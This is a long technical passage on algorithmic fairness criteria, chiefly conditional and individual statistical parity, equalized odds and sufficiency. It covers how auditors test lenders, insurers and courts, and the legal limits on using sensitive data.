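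In California, the researchers tested nine large insurers. Seven had p-values below 0.001, which is strong evidence that their quotes depended on minority share even at the same level of risk. The exceptions were Berkshire Hathaway (0.488) and Mercury (0.925). In Texas and in Illinois outside Chicago, every insurer they tested had a p-value below 0.001.

The researchers also ran the test with a yes-or-no version of S, based on whether California's regulator classed a zip code as "underserved", a label for poorer areas with large minority populations and many uninsured drivers. Progressive's p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.365. When they instead split zip codes by minority percentage, Progressive passed at some thresholds (p = 0.698 at 30%) and failed at others (p = 0.002 at 40%). Dividing a continuous attribute into two groups can hide differences within each group.

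The difference in price can be small even when the p-value is small. For one insurer's property damage premium, Ritov and colleagues estimated that white customers paid $1.54 less than the risk in their area predicted and minority customers paid $1.65 more. They assumed that the insurer has the same number of customers in every zip code, which they call clearly unrealistic. The risk measure also covers all drivers in a zip code, not just those like the teacher, so some of the dependence could reflect differences in risk that it misses.

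The test conditions on an area's risk and not on everything the insurer knows, so it is a test of conditional statistical parity. If it had conditioned on zip code, there would have been nothing to compare, because each zip code has only one minority share.

### Why no test works for every population

Cells with only one person put a mathematical limit on all tests of this kind. Suppose a bank approves all experienced applicants and refuses all young ones, and its files are so detailed that no two people ever match. An auditor has 8,000 decisions and wants a test that, for any population, raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when individual statistical parity holds.

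Suppose we draw 3.2 billion people at random from the bank's wider population and treat this pool as its own population. Each person has a unique file, so every cell contains one person and the criterion holds. The test is therefore allowed to raise an alarm for at most 5% of samples from the pool. But 8,000 random draws from the pool look just like 8,000 draws from the original population unless the same person is drawn twice, which has about a 1% chance. The test can therefore raise an alarm for the original bank at most about 6% of the time. A larger pool brings this limit as close to 5% as we like, so the test can do no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

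*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the general result by resampling in this way. The result applies whenever no single value of the conditioning variable has a positive probability. If the variable is discrete, testing is possible because values recur and the auditor can compare people who share them. Shah and Peters (2018) proved the original theorem in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, and showed that the limit remains even if the auditor rules out finite pools and considers only continuous distributions.

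*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls the difficulty a "blind spot". For any population in which the criterion fails, there is another in which it holds but which the test cannot distinguish from the first. In lending, the second population might be the applicants to a bank that lends only if the tenth decimal place of an applicant's debt-to-income ratio is even, when that digit happens to be even for every experienced applicant and odd for every young one. This rule is blind and satisfies the criterion, yet it makes the same decisions as a rule that openly refuses the young. An auditor who checks the tenth decimal place would still miss a rule that uses the eleventh.

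An auditor could instead require only that the false alarm rate settle at 5% as the data grow, with no guarantee of how soon this happens in a particular population. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that even tests of this weaker kind miss some violations. For any such test, there is a population that violates the criterion but in which the test eventually does hardly better than chance, even as the data keep growing. Earlier papers had incorrectly claimed that their tests avoided this defect. Sutherland also gave a test that does at least slightly better than chance against every violation and eventually detects all those above a chosen size.

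To learn more than this, an auditor has to make assumptions about the population. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews methods that assume smoothness. A local permutation test puts people with similar features into bins, shuffles the group labels within each bin many times, and checks whether the decisions are more strongly linked to the real labels than to the shuffled ones. If approval rates or the mix of groups change very little within a bin, shuffling adds almost no false alarms. If both change sharply, as they might around a cutoff, the test can raise the same false alarms as situation testing. The p-values for the insurers likewise depend on assumptions about how quotes and minority shares vary with risk.

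### Asking the model twice

Instead of searching for people who match, an auditor who can run the model can create an exact match by submitting a file twice and changing only S. This works however many features there are. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), which Ritov and colleagues quote, American judges similarly described the central question in employment discrimination as whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

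If a model is deterministic, a single pair with different answers proves that it uses S. A pair with the same answer is weaker evidence, but many such pairs can limit how often S could matter. If the auditor changes S in 3,000 randomly chosen files and the answer never changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing S would affect the answer for at most about 0.1% of such files. If the model involves chance and the auditor can't fix the random draw, the auditor can submit each version many times and compare how often each answer occurs.

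The theorem of Shah and Peters concerns data in which group membership may depend on the features in unknown and arbitrarily complicated ways. It doesn't apply to a paired experiment, because there the auditor assigns S. Each file appears once in each group, so every cell contains a comparison.

Paired queries and situation testing can give opposite results for the same rule. The simulated bank in Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiment uses only salary and account balance, so changing an applicant's gender would never change its decision. Paired queries would find no cases of discrimination, while situation testing found between 55 and 204. The paired result is correct for individual statistical parity. Alvarez and Ruggieri would also see it as showing the weakness of changing one attribute while holding everything else equal, since the bank's inputs already reflect the effects of gender.

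Not every feature can stay the same when S changes. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a woman who is attracted to women. If an auditor changes her sex in the file, either her sexual orientation or the sex she is attracted to has to change as well.

Free text causes a related difficulty because it has no separate field for sex or race. To audit a language model that screens résumés, an auditor typically has to change a name or a pronoun instead. A new name may also suggest a different age or social class, and the model's answer may vary for reasons unrelated to what the name suggests. The auditor can estimate this background variation by also swapping names within the same group. Audits of human decision makers have the same problem with names. Alvarez and Ruggieri cite the best-known example of such an audit, a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious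 résumés.

### Who needs sensitive data

A blind rule needs no sensitive data about real people, and neither do paired queries, because the auditor can invent the values of S. Local comparisons, situation testing and kernel tests do need such data, because they use observed decisions. Ritov and colleagues avoided collecting drivers' race by using the minority share of each zip code, which was possible because their quotes varied only by zip code.

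Privacy law can make such data hard to obtain. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, with some exceptions. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age, so the bank could check its treatment of young applicants under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception that allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These systems include many tools for credit scoring and recruitment. Providers must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. As Kamishima pointed out in the July 2026 talk, they must also record why they needed the data and why other data would not have been enough. Kamishima thinks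 this provision resolved a conflict between privacy and fairness.

The 2024 form of the exception covers providers, the organizations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. A bank that only uses a scoring system it bought cannot rely on the exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, as part of a wider set of changes to the Act. The European Parliament approved an amended package in June 2026, and its press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the package as a simplification that maintains the law's main provisions. The Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

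## Which features the criterion may condition on

In the insurance test by Ritov and colleagues, every insurer would have passed if the comparison had been within zip codes instead of between areas with similar accident costs. The choice of features to hold fixed can therefore determine a test's result before anyone looks at the decisions. A designer can hold all, some or none of the non-sensitive features fixed.

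### From no features to all of them

Let L be the features that a criterion conditions on. Conditional statistical parity is

Ŷ ⊥ S | L.

If L is empty, the whole population forms one cell and the condition is statistical parity. If L is all of X, the condition is individual statistical parity. Otherwise, L contains the features that someone considers legitimate reasons for treating people differently. The mortgage bank might include income and education but not marital status. It would then have to accept young and experienced applicants at the same rate within each combination of income and education.

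Ritov and colleagues put all these conditions into one definition. A variable satisfies conditional parity with respect to S given Z if, at each value of Z, its distribution is the same for every value of S. The variable may be a decision, a price or a set of features that a model has learned. Z may be empty, contain features, or be the outcome Y, which gives equalized odds. They argue that every claim of discrimination involves such a comparison. A woman at a consulting firm who complains that men in her position earn more implicitly accepts that the firm may pay other positions differently.

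They also give an example in which an empty L seems wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that in Washington State an African American adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues object that the two groups might use cannabis at different rates, so this ratio alone doesn't establish that the police targeted African Americans. But they think plain statistical parity is suitable for places at public secondary schools, because background should not matter and a school can draw lots.

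Adding features to L weakens the protection for groups as a whole. As with individual parity, the gap between two groups' overall acceptance rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between their distributions across the cells. If L is empty, there is only one cell, so the distance is zero and the two rates must be equal. Each added feature divides the cells further, which can increase the distance but never reduce it. Even so, a rule can satisfy the criterion with a short list of features and fail it with a longer one.

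Blindness guarantees parity only when L is all of X. Suppose L contains income alone and a blind rule also rewards savings. If one group has lower savings at the same income, the rule will accept fewer of its members at that income, and conditional parity will fail. To prevent this, the designer may have to use the sensitive attribute S, at least while training the model.

### Explained and unexplained differences

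In 2011, Žliobaitė and colleagues set out to remove only the unexplained part of a gap between groups. They gave an example from the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records, in which women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. They argued that giving both sexes the same average income would pay men less for the same hours. But men in the dataset work only about 16% longer and earn almost three times as much, so hours would explain little of the income gap if pay were proportional to them.

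They illustrate their method with an imaginary university that has two programs. Medicine accepts 15% of its 800 female applicants and 25% of its 200 male applicants. Computer science accepts 35% of 200 women and 45% of 800 men. Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 percentage points. To find how much of this gap the choice of program explains, they estimate the rate at which each program would have accepted applicants if it had treated the sexes equally. They use the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At these rates, the university would accept 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of program therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the method should remove the other 10.

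Using each program's actual overall acceptance rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and lower the unexplained part to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because bias against women, who make up most of medicine's applicants, lowers medicine's rate. A classifier that treated 17% as the correct rate would transfer the bias from gender to program.

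In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues applied conditional statistical parity to pretrial detention decisions. They required equal detention rates across racial groups among defendants with the same "legitimate" risk factors. Their data, which ProPublica had compiled, covered 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending within two years from every recorded feature except race, then looked for the rule that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30% of defendants.

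The best rule detains everyone above a single risk threshold. It doesn't use race, so it satisfies individual statistical parity given the recorded features, but it detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Statistical parity requires different thresholds for the two groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only the number of prior convictions as a legitimate factor, and parity among defendants with similar numbers (none, one or two, three or four, and five or more) also requires different thresholds. Under either requirement, the court detains some people whom the single threshold would release, and releases an equal number with higher estimated risks.

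| Features conditioned on | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 9% |
| Prior convictions | 10% | 4% |
| All recorded features except race | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the baseline for the other two. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the choice of legitimate factors strongly affects the results, and that the condition has no effect if every variable counts as legitimate.

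These losses depend on arrests being a good measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that difference affects both the risk estimates and the records of past offenses. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a paper on European equality law, explains that an association between a protected characteristic and a measured outcome may come from faulty measurement or from real inequality, and that deciding between them takes evidence beyond the data.

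Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, call the members of L "fair variables". They measure violations by averaging the absolute gap between the groups across cells, weighted by cell size. For the biased university the result is 10 points. Because the gaps are absolute, a cell that favors women can't cancel out one that favors men.

Xu and colleagues also discuss a college that admits applicants by qualifications and choice of department. They say its decisions are fair given department, which is correct in their causal diagram because the diagram has no connection between gender and qualifications. If the women applying to a department had better grades than the men, a college that rewarded grades would admit a larger share of the women. Parity would then fail given department alone but still hold given department and grades.

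### One more feature can change the answer

In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that approves half of its male and half of its female applicants. But it approves men more often at each income level, and the overall rates match only because the women have higher incomes.

Suppose that loan size also matters, and that the lender treats men and women alike when they have the same income and ask for the same size of loan. At every income level, three quarters of the men ask for small loans and three quarters of the women ask for large ones. The last two columns of the table show approval rates by loan size that are consistent with the original figures.

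| Income | Share of men | Share of women | Men approved | Women approved | Small loans approved, either sex | Large loans approved, either sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | – | – |

Among applicants with medium incomes, for example, the lender approves 60% of the men (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%) and 40% of the women (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%). There is no disparity when L is empty. Adding income to L creates a gap of 20 percentage points at every income level, and then adding loan size removes it.

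Ghassemi and colleagues say the lender appears to discriminate if applicants with the same income are equally qualified. Someone who asks for a larger loan on the same income may be less likely to repay it, which would be a reason to condition on loan size too. But if the lender's own staff had steered women toward larger loans, conditioning on loan size would hide part of the discrimination. The approval rates would be the same in either case.

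### Proxies and redlining

The main objection to a long list of features is that a decision maker can discriminate through each one. The appendix "Catalog of Evils", by Dwork and colleagues, describes several ways to do this. One is discrimination by redundant encoding, in which a decision maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with a practically equivalent one. For instance, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay. The "Gaydar" study found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. Such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows they exist.

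A well-known case is redlining, which the *Encyclopedia of Chicago*, quoted by Dwork and colleagues, defines as arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to particular neighborhoods, generally because the residents are people of color or poor. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, all with the same income. In group A, 800 live in the north of a city and 200 in the south, while in group B these numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone from the north and nobody from the south. Parity fails if L contains only income, because the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Adding neighborhood to L makes parity hold, because both groups have the same approval rate within each neighborhood.

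Once L includes neighborhood, the total variation distance between the groups is 0.6, so this lender produces the largest gap the criterion allows. In a completely segregated city, the lender could refuse everyone in group B and still satisfy the criterion, just as a bank can refuse every young applicant when no two files match.

A decision maker doesn't need to intend any of this. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe an automated system that St. George's Hospital Medical School used to screen applicants. By their account, the school built it from past decisions in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native English speakers made more of these mistakes, and the system came to associate birthplace and address with rejection. It still did this after non-native applicants' English improved, and could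 reject an excellent candidate because of their birthplace. If X includes birthplace and address, decisions like these can satisfy individual statistical parity.

Removing every proxy from the data would also remove useful information. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that a postcode may reveal a borrower's race but also indicates local property prices, which matter for a loan. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that legitimate features with no correlation to race are hard to find.

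A designer can instead leave a feature out of L while still letting the rule use it. A lender could then use postcodes to value houses, but it would violate parity if doing so led to different approval rates across groups for applicants with the same income. Individual statistical parity doesn't allow this option because it conditions on every feature in X.

### What the task or the law can justify

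The usual reply to the objection about proxies is to restrict L to features that the decision justifies. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain that an auditor who leaves out a relevant feature, such as payment history, may find discrimination where there is none, while one who includes an irrelevant feature may miss discrimination that exists. They call the second error included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

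Their main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). From 1955, the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement unlawful, whatever the company's motives. A statistician who compared Black and white employees only with others of the same education would have missed the effect of the requirement, which was what the court had to judge. Jung and colleagues note that controlling for a borrower's neighborhood would conceal redlining in the same way.

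One proposal is to condition on estimated risk instead of a list of features. An analyst first uses all available information, including race, to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome the decision maker cares about. The analyst then compares how often people with similar risks in different groups receive a given decision. A diploma requirement can't hide a disparity in this test unless diplomas predict performance. Finally, the analyst calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

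Jung and colleagues tried this on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. They found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with a similar estimated risk of carrying one. These disparities were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded feature.

The method needs a clear outcome and reliable records of it. It also allows decisions that violate individual statistical parity. Jung and colleagues cite evidence that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so their method would estimate a lower risk for a woman than for a man with the same file. A court could pass their test while releasing the woman and detaining the man, even though the two have the same features.

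*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) uses United Kingdom law to separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones. British courts treat some features as exact proxies for a protected characteristic. They have held that pregnancy is an exact proxy for sex, as was a state retirement age that differed between men and women. Less favorable treatment because of an exact proxy is direct discrimination, which the decision maker generally cannot justify. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination, which the decision maker can justify by showing that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as making sure that borrowers repay.

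For Sargeant and Magnusson, a feature is legitimate if it would belong in a true model of the outcome. Hair length correlates with gender but has no plausible effect on repayment, so a lender should not use it. Zip codes are legitimate in pricing flood insurance because they carry information about the land, but a university has no comparable reason to use them in admissions. A list of legitimate features therefore has to be written for a specific decision rather than for a dataset.

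But nobody can observe the true model, and whether a feature is legal doesn't always depend on its predictive value. Sex helped to predict insurance claims, but a European Court of Justice ruling that took effect in 2012 stopped European insurers from using it to assess risk. Although many people would find it unfair for a British lender to reject applicants for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone, Sargeant and Magnusson say the law allows it, since neither income nor spending habits are protected characteristics.

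### Who chooses the features

Žliobaitė and colleagues want the law or an expert in the field to name the explanatory attributes. They suggest that working hours may be a good explanation for a difference in salary, but that being recorded as a "husband" or "wife" is a poor one because it is closely tied to gender. Xu and colleagues would let either the decision makers or their inspectors choose. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which discusses demographic targets for AI-generated content, stresses that the formula for conditional parity does not justify the choice of features.

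In practice, authors often pick plausible features. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) uses bands of credit scores as the legitimate control in one lending example and income in another. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people affected by AI assess its fairness, one participant who favored conditional statistical parity named job, credit history and savings as the conditions that applicants should share. These choices would produce different cells, so they could lead to different verdicts on the same lender.

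A lender that chose its own list L could include neighborhood and redline without violating parity. A regulator could set L instead, as Dwork and colleagues imagined for the similarity metric. This would be easier than specifying a metric, because the regulator would only have to decide whether to include each feature, not set a distance for each pair of people.

Individual statistical parity conditions on every recorded feature, so whoever decides what to record also decides which features count. If a lender starts to collect data on shopping habits, those data become part of X, and two applicants who shop differently but whose records otherwise match no longer have to receive the same treatment.

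### When the sensitive attribute has shaped the features

Even a relevant feature may be a result of the sensitive attribute. Suppose that discrimination in the job market lowers every woman's salary by $10,000. Write U for what a person would earn without discrimination and let S be 1 for women and 0 for men. A person's actual salary is then

X = U − 10,000 × S.

A lender that approves everyone who earns at least $50,000 doesn't use sex, so it satisfies individual statistical parity. It refuses a woman who earns $45,000. If she were a man, she would earn $55,000 and get the loan.

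Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, concerns this second comparison. It starts from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Let E be what the decision maker has observed about a person, and write Ŷ<sub>S←s</sub> for the prediction that the model implies if S is set to s and every variable that depends on S changes accordingly. Ritov and colleagues state the condition as

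P(Ŷ<sub>S←s</sub> | E = e) = P(Ŷ<sub>S←s′</sub> | E = e)

for any two values s and s′. To check it for the woman who earns $45,000, an analyst first works out that her U is $55,000, then sets S to 0, recalculates her salary and applies the lender's rule again.

The lender could satisfy counterfactual fairness by adding $10,000 to every woman's salary before applying the threshold. Its decisions would then depend only on U, which doesn't change with sex. But it would approve a woman who earns $45,000 and refuse a man who earns the same, which violates individual statistical parity. So neither condition implies the other. Situation testing with Alvarez and Ruggieri's causal model differs from the ordinary version for the same reason.

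Which comparison is more appropriate depends partly on the decision. A borrower repays a mortgage out of her actual salary, so a lender has some reason to consider that salary even if it is unjustly low. An employer who treats past salary as a sign of skill has no such reason, because the woman is as skilled as a man who earns $55,000.

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) notes a more basic difficulty: it is hard to imagine an intervention that changes someone's race or sex. Some statisticians therefore insist that neither can be treated as a cause ("no causation without manipulation"). One alternative is to study the effects of perceived race or sex, since an experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant. Imai and Jiang prefer to condition on how the decision would affect each person. For example, a judge should treat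 racial groups alike among arrestees who would commit a new crime if released but not if detained. This avoids imagining a change of race, but nobody can observe what the same arrestee would do under both decisions.

A causal approach also leaves open which effects of the sensitive attribute are acceptable. Ritov and colleagues imagine a church that scores Christian applicants for the priesthood by their suitability and gives everyone else zero. A charismatic atheist would have got the job if he had been a Christian, so the church violates counterfactual fairness, though few people would object to its requirement. Path-specific versions of the criterion deal with such cases by prohibiting only some of the routes through which S can affect a decision. In Xu and colleagues' example of college admissions, gender may fairly affect the decision through the applicant's choice of department, but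 not directly. Someone still has to decide which routes are fair, as with the choice of what belongs in L.

### Measuring and enforcing parity within cells

Once L is fixed, a designer still has to combine the disparities in different cells into one number and train a model to reduce it. Ghassemi and colleagues do both with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Within each cell, they measure the Wasserstein distance (in its simplest form, the earthmover distance) between the two groups' predictions. For yes-or-no decisions, this distance equals the difference in approval rates. For other predictions, it can also reflect differences that averages miss. For example, it is 2 percentage points for the lender that quotes 6% interest to one group and either 4% or 8% to the other.

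Their first measure combines the distances D(l) from the cells l as

(Σ Q(l) D(l)<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>.

The weights Q add up to one, and a larger p puts more emphasis on the worst cells. With p = 1, which they use in their experiments, the measure is a weighted average of the disparities in each cell. For the lender whose approval rates differ by 20 points at every income level, it is 0.2 whatever the weights. When disparities vary between cells, equal weights count a cell of ten people as much as a cell of ten thousand. Weighting by population avoids this, but a severe disparity in a small cell can then have almost no effect on the measure.

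The second measure uses optimal transport again to combine the cells. It moves one group's distribution over L onto the other's, with a penalty of D(l) for people who stay in cell l and an infinite penalty for moving anyone to another cell. The disparity is therefore infinite whenever the groups have different mixes of legitimate features, as men and women do in the lending example. For training, Ghassemi and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a large finite one.

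To train a model, they minimize

prediction error + λ × disparity.

A larger λ makes the disparity smaller but usually leads to more errors. The method is called FairLeap when it uses the first measure and FairBiT when it uses the second. Both train on the whole dataset at once, which helps when some cells contain few people, and the finished model can make predictions without anyone's sensitive attribute.

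Xu and colleagues had already developed a training method for conditional parity, in which a second model tries to detect group membership. Ghassemi and colleagues show that the method's penalty can be small even when the disparity is not. For yes-or-no predictions in a single cell, the penalty equals q(1 − q) times the gap in approval rates, where q is one group's share of the cell. A gap of 20 percentage points gives a penalty of 0.05 if the groups are equally large, but only about 0.002 if one group makes up 1% of the cell.

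Ghassemi and colleagues compared the methods on four standard datasets, two for classification (Adult and a survey of drug use) and two for predicting a number (law school records and crime rates in American communities). They trained small neural networks and averaged the results over ten runs. Under the second measure of disparity, some version of FairBiT was on the Pareto frontier for all four datasets, meaning that no other method they tried was both fairer and more accurate. When FairLeap and the first measure both used equal weights, FairLeap was also on the frontier for all four. Xu and colleagues' method reached the frontier only on the law school data, and only under the first measure.

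These comparisons somewhat favor the new methods, since each did best on the measure it was designed to reduce. Two simpler approaches performed as expected. A model that used only the features in L achieved exact conditional parity, because everyone in a cell received the same prediction, but was much less accurate. A method that adjusted the data to make all the features roughly independent of the sensitive attribute was about as accurate as a model with no fairness constraint, but did not achieve parity within cells.

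## Applying the same step to equalized odds and sufficiency

The step that turns statistical parity into individual statistical parity also works on other group criteria. Kamishima applies it to equalized odds and sufficiency, adding X to the conditions of each. The results are individual equalized odds,

Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, X,

and individual sufficiency,

Y ⊥ S | Ŷ, X.

For the mortgage bank, individual equalized odds compares young and experienced applicants who have the same file and the same eventual outcome. The bank must approve the same share of each age group among those who will repay, and likewise among those who will default. Individual sufficiency compares applicants who have the same file and the same prediction, and requires both age groups to repay at the same rate.

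Kamishima recommends these criteria where "parity of errors" matters at the level of individuals, and takes "treating alike" to mean making errors at similar rates. According to the 2023 slides, Kamishima intends the criteria to counter inductive bias, which a learning method introduces when it generalizes from examples. Imai and Jiang had already written out versions of parity, equalized odds and sufficiency that condition on a set of covariates, under other names.

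*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a criterion with a confusingly similar name, "individual equalized counterfactual odds", which Pfohl and colleagues proposed for predicting clinical risk. Unlike Kamishima's criteria, it needs a causal model, to determine whether a patient's prediction would change if the patient's sensitive attribute were different and the outcome were the same.

### Error rates within a cell

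A bank doesn't know who will repay when it makes its decision. It works from the features X, perhaps the sensitive attribute S, and perhaps a random draw. Among applicants with the same features and group, the prediction therefore carries no information about the outcome:

Ŷ ⊥ Y | X, S.

If a lender approves 90% of group A's high scorers by lottery, it approves 90% of those who will repay and 90% of those who will default. Comparing the groups' error rates within a cell therefore amounts to comparing their approval rates.

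Kamishima does not draw this conclusion, but it takes only a line of algebra. If individual parity holds, then for any group s and outcome y in cell x,

P(Ŷ | s, y, x) = P(Ŷ | s, x) = P(Ŷ | x).

The first step holds because the rule doesn't take Y as an input, and the second follows from individual parity. The result doesn't depend on s, so individual equalized odds holds too.

For the reverse, suppose that individual equalized odds holds and that every combination of group and outcome occurs in the cell. The probability P(Ŷ | s, y, x) can't vary with y, because the outcome isn't an input to the rule, and it can't vary with s, because of equalized odds. So it is the same for everyone in the cell, which gives individual parity. *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of University of Oxford course notes, calls the general form of this argument "intersection" and says it can fail when some combinations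 never occur.

With two groups, individual equalized odds implies individual parity if the groups share at least one outcome. If some members of each group repay, for example, equalized odds requires the groups to have equal approval rates among repayers, and these are also their approval rates in the whole cell. The argument fails only if everyone in one group repays and everyone in the other defaults. The bank could then approve the first group and refuse the second, which would violate individual parity but not individual equalized odds, because no two people from different groups would have the same outcome.

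Apart from such cells, the two criteria permit the same rules. Yet Kamishima's table of criteria labels individual parity "unaware" and individual equalized odds "aware". The second label doesn't fit when a rule makes its predictions without information about the outcome beyond X and S. Every blind rule of this kind satisfies individual parity and therefore individual equalized odds. An auditor who tested the bank for individual equalized odds would have to wait years for the outcomes and would learn nothing that wasn't already clear from the approval rates.

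At the group level, parity and equalized odds conflict unless the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is uninformative about the outcome. They are compatible within a cell because the prediction is always uninformative there. The rule can still be useful because it can distinguish between cells. *FairBalance* (2021) emphasizes that a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Equalized odds loses this advantage within a cell, where no rule can predict perfectly unless X and S determine the outcome.

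### When the prediction and the outcome are linked

The two criteria can differ if the decision maker knows something that the records omit. Suppose a loan officer learns in interviews which applicants have secure jobs and approves exactly those applicants. In one cell, 80% of group A and 60% of group B have secure jobs. Everyone with a secure job repays, and everyone else defaults. The officer makes no mistakes, so individual equalized odds holds, but individual parity fails by 20 percentage points.

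They can also differ if the decision affects the outcome. *Classification* notes that the standard framework assumes this doesn't happen, although it often does. Suppose a court uses a lottery to detain half the defendants with the same features. Nobody reoffends while detained, but 10% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend if released. If each group has 100 defendants and 50 are detained, 95 members of group A do not reoffend, of whom 50 were detained (53%). In group B, 90 do not reoffend, of whom 50 were detained (56%). The lottery satisfies individual parity but violates individual equalized odds, even though it ignores group membership.

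### A cell with different default rates

Individual sufficiency is a different kind of requirement. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 applicants from group A, 10% of whom will default, and 1,000 from group B, 20% of whom will default. The applicants have identical records, so the difference must come from something the lender did not record. Let Ŷ be a score that estimates each applicant's probability of default.

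A blind rule gives everyone in the cell the same score. The most accurate score is 15%, the average default rate. Among the people with that score, 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, so individual sufficiency fails. A lender that uses group membership can instead give group A a score of 10% and group B 20%. Both scores are accurate, and individual sufficiency holds because no score covers people from both groups. But applicants with identical features now receive different scores.

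| Score | Individual parity | Individual equalized odds | Individual sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for everyone | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 10% for group A, 20% for group B | Fails | Fails | Holds |

No other score can satisfy both individual parity and individual sufficiency in this cell. At the group level, parity and sufficiency together require equal base rates. By the same argument, individual parity and individual sufficiency together require both groups in a cell to default at the same rate, which means

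Y ⊥ S | X.

Conversely, if this condition holds, any rule without access to Y satisfies individual sufficiency, because the prediction adds no information about the outcome beyond what X and S provide. So for a rule that satisfies individual parity, individual sufficiency reduces to Y ⊥ S | X. Whether this holds depends only on the population and the choice of features, so retraining the model can't make it true. The lender would have to record different features, such as job security, that account for the difference in default rates.

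When Y ⊥ S | X holds, individual sufficiency does not prevent unequal treatment. If both groups in a cell defaulted at the same rate, a lender could approve 90% of group A and 10% of group B in that cell and still satisfy individual sufficiency.

The criterion doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the lender swapped the scores by mistake, giving group A 20% and group B 10%, each score would still belong to only one group, so individual sufficiency would hold. Calibration by group, which is stricter, requires that of the people in each group who score 20%, 20% default. This rules out the swapped scores.

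As with individual parity, applying a threshold to the scores can change whether individual sufficiency is satisfied. If the lender uses the accurate group-specific scores and approves everyone with a score below 25%, its decisions satisfy individual parity but violate individual sufficiency, because the approved members of the two groups default at different rates. With a threshold of 15%, the lender would approve all of group A and none of group B, so its decisions would violate individual parity but satisfy individual sufficiency.

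According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces approximate sufficiency at the group level, provided the model can detect group membership. It can often do so from the other features, so a lender can often achieve group sufficiency with a blind model. Within a cell, however, those features are constant, and only S can separate the groups. A blind model therefore can't achieve individual sufficiency if the groups in a cell have different default rates.

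### From cells back to groups

All three group criteria can fail even when all three individual criteria hold. The lender in the earlier example approves 90% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers, and 80% of group A and 30% of group B have high scores. If 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers would repay, whatever their group, and approvals within each cell are random, then Y ⊥ S | X and every individual criterion holds.

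| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 76% | 41% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 81% | 50% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 51% | 26% |
| Would repay, among those approved | 88% | 76% |

The cause is again the groups' different mixes of scores. Imai and Jiang note that this problem, known as inframarginality, affects every criterion of this kind.

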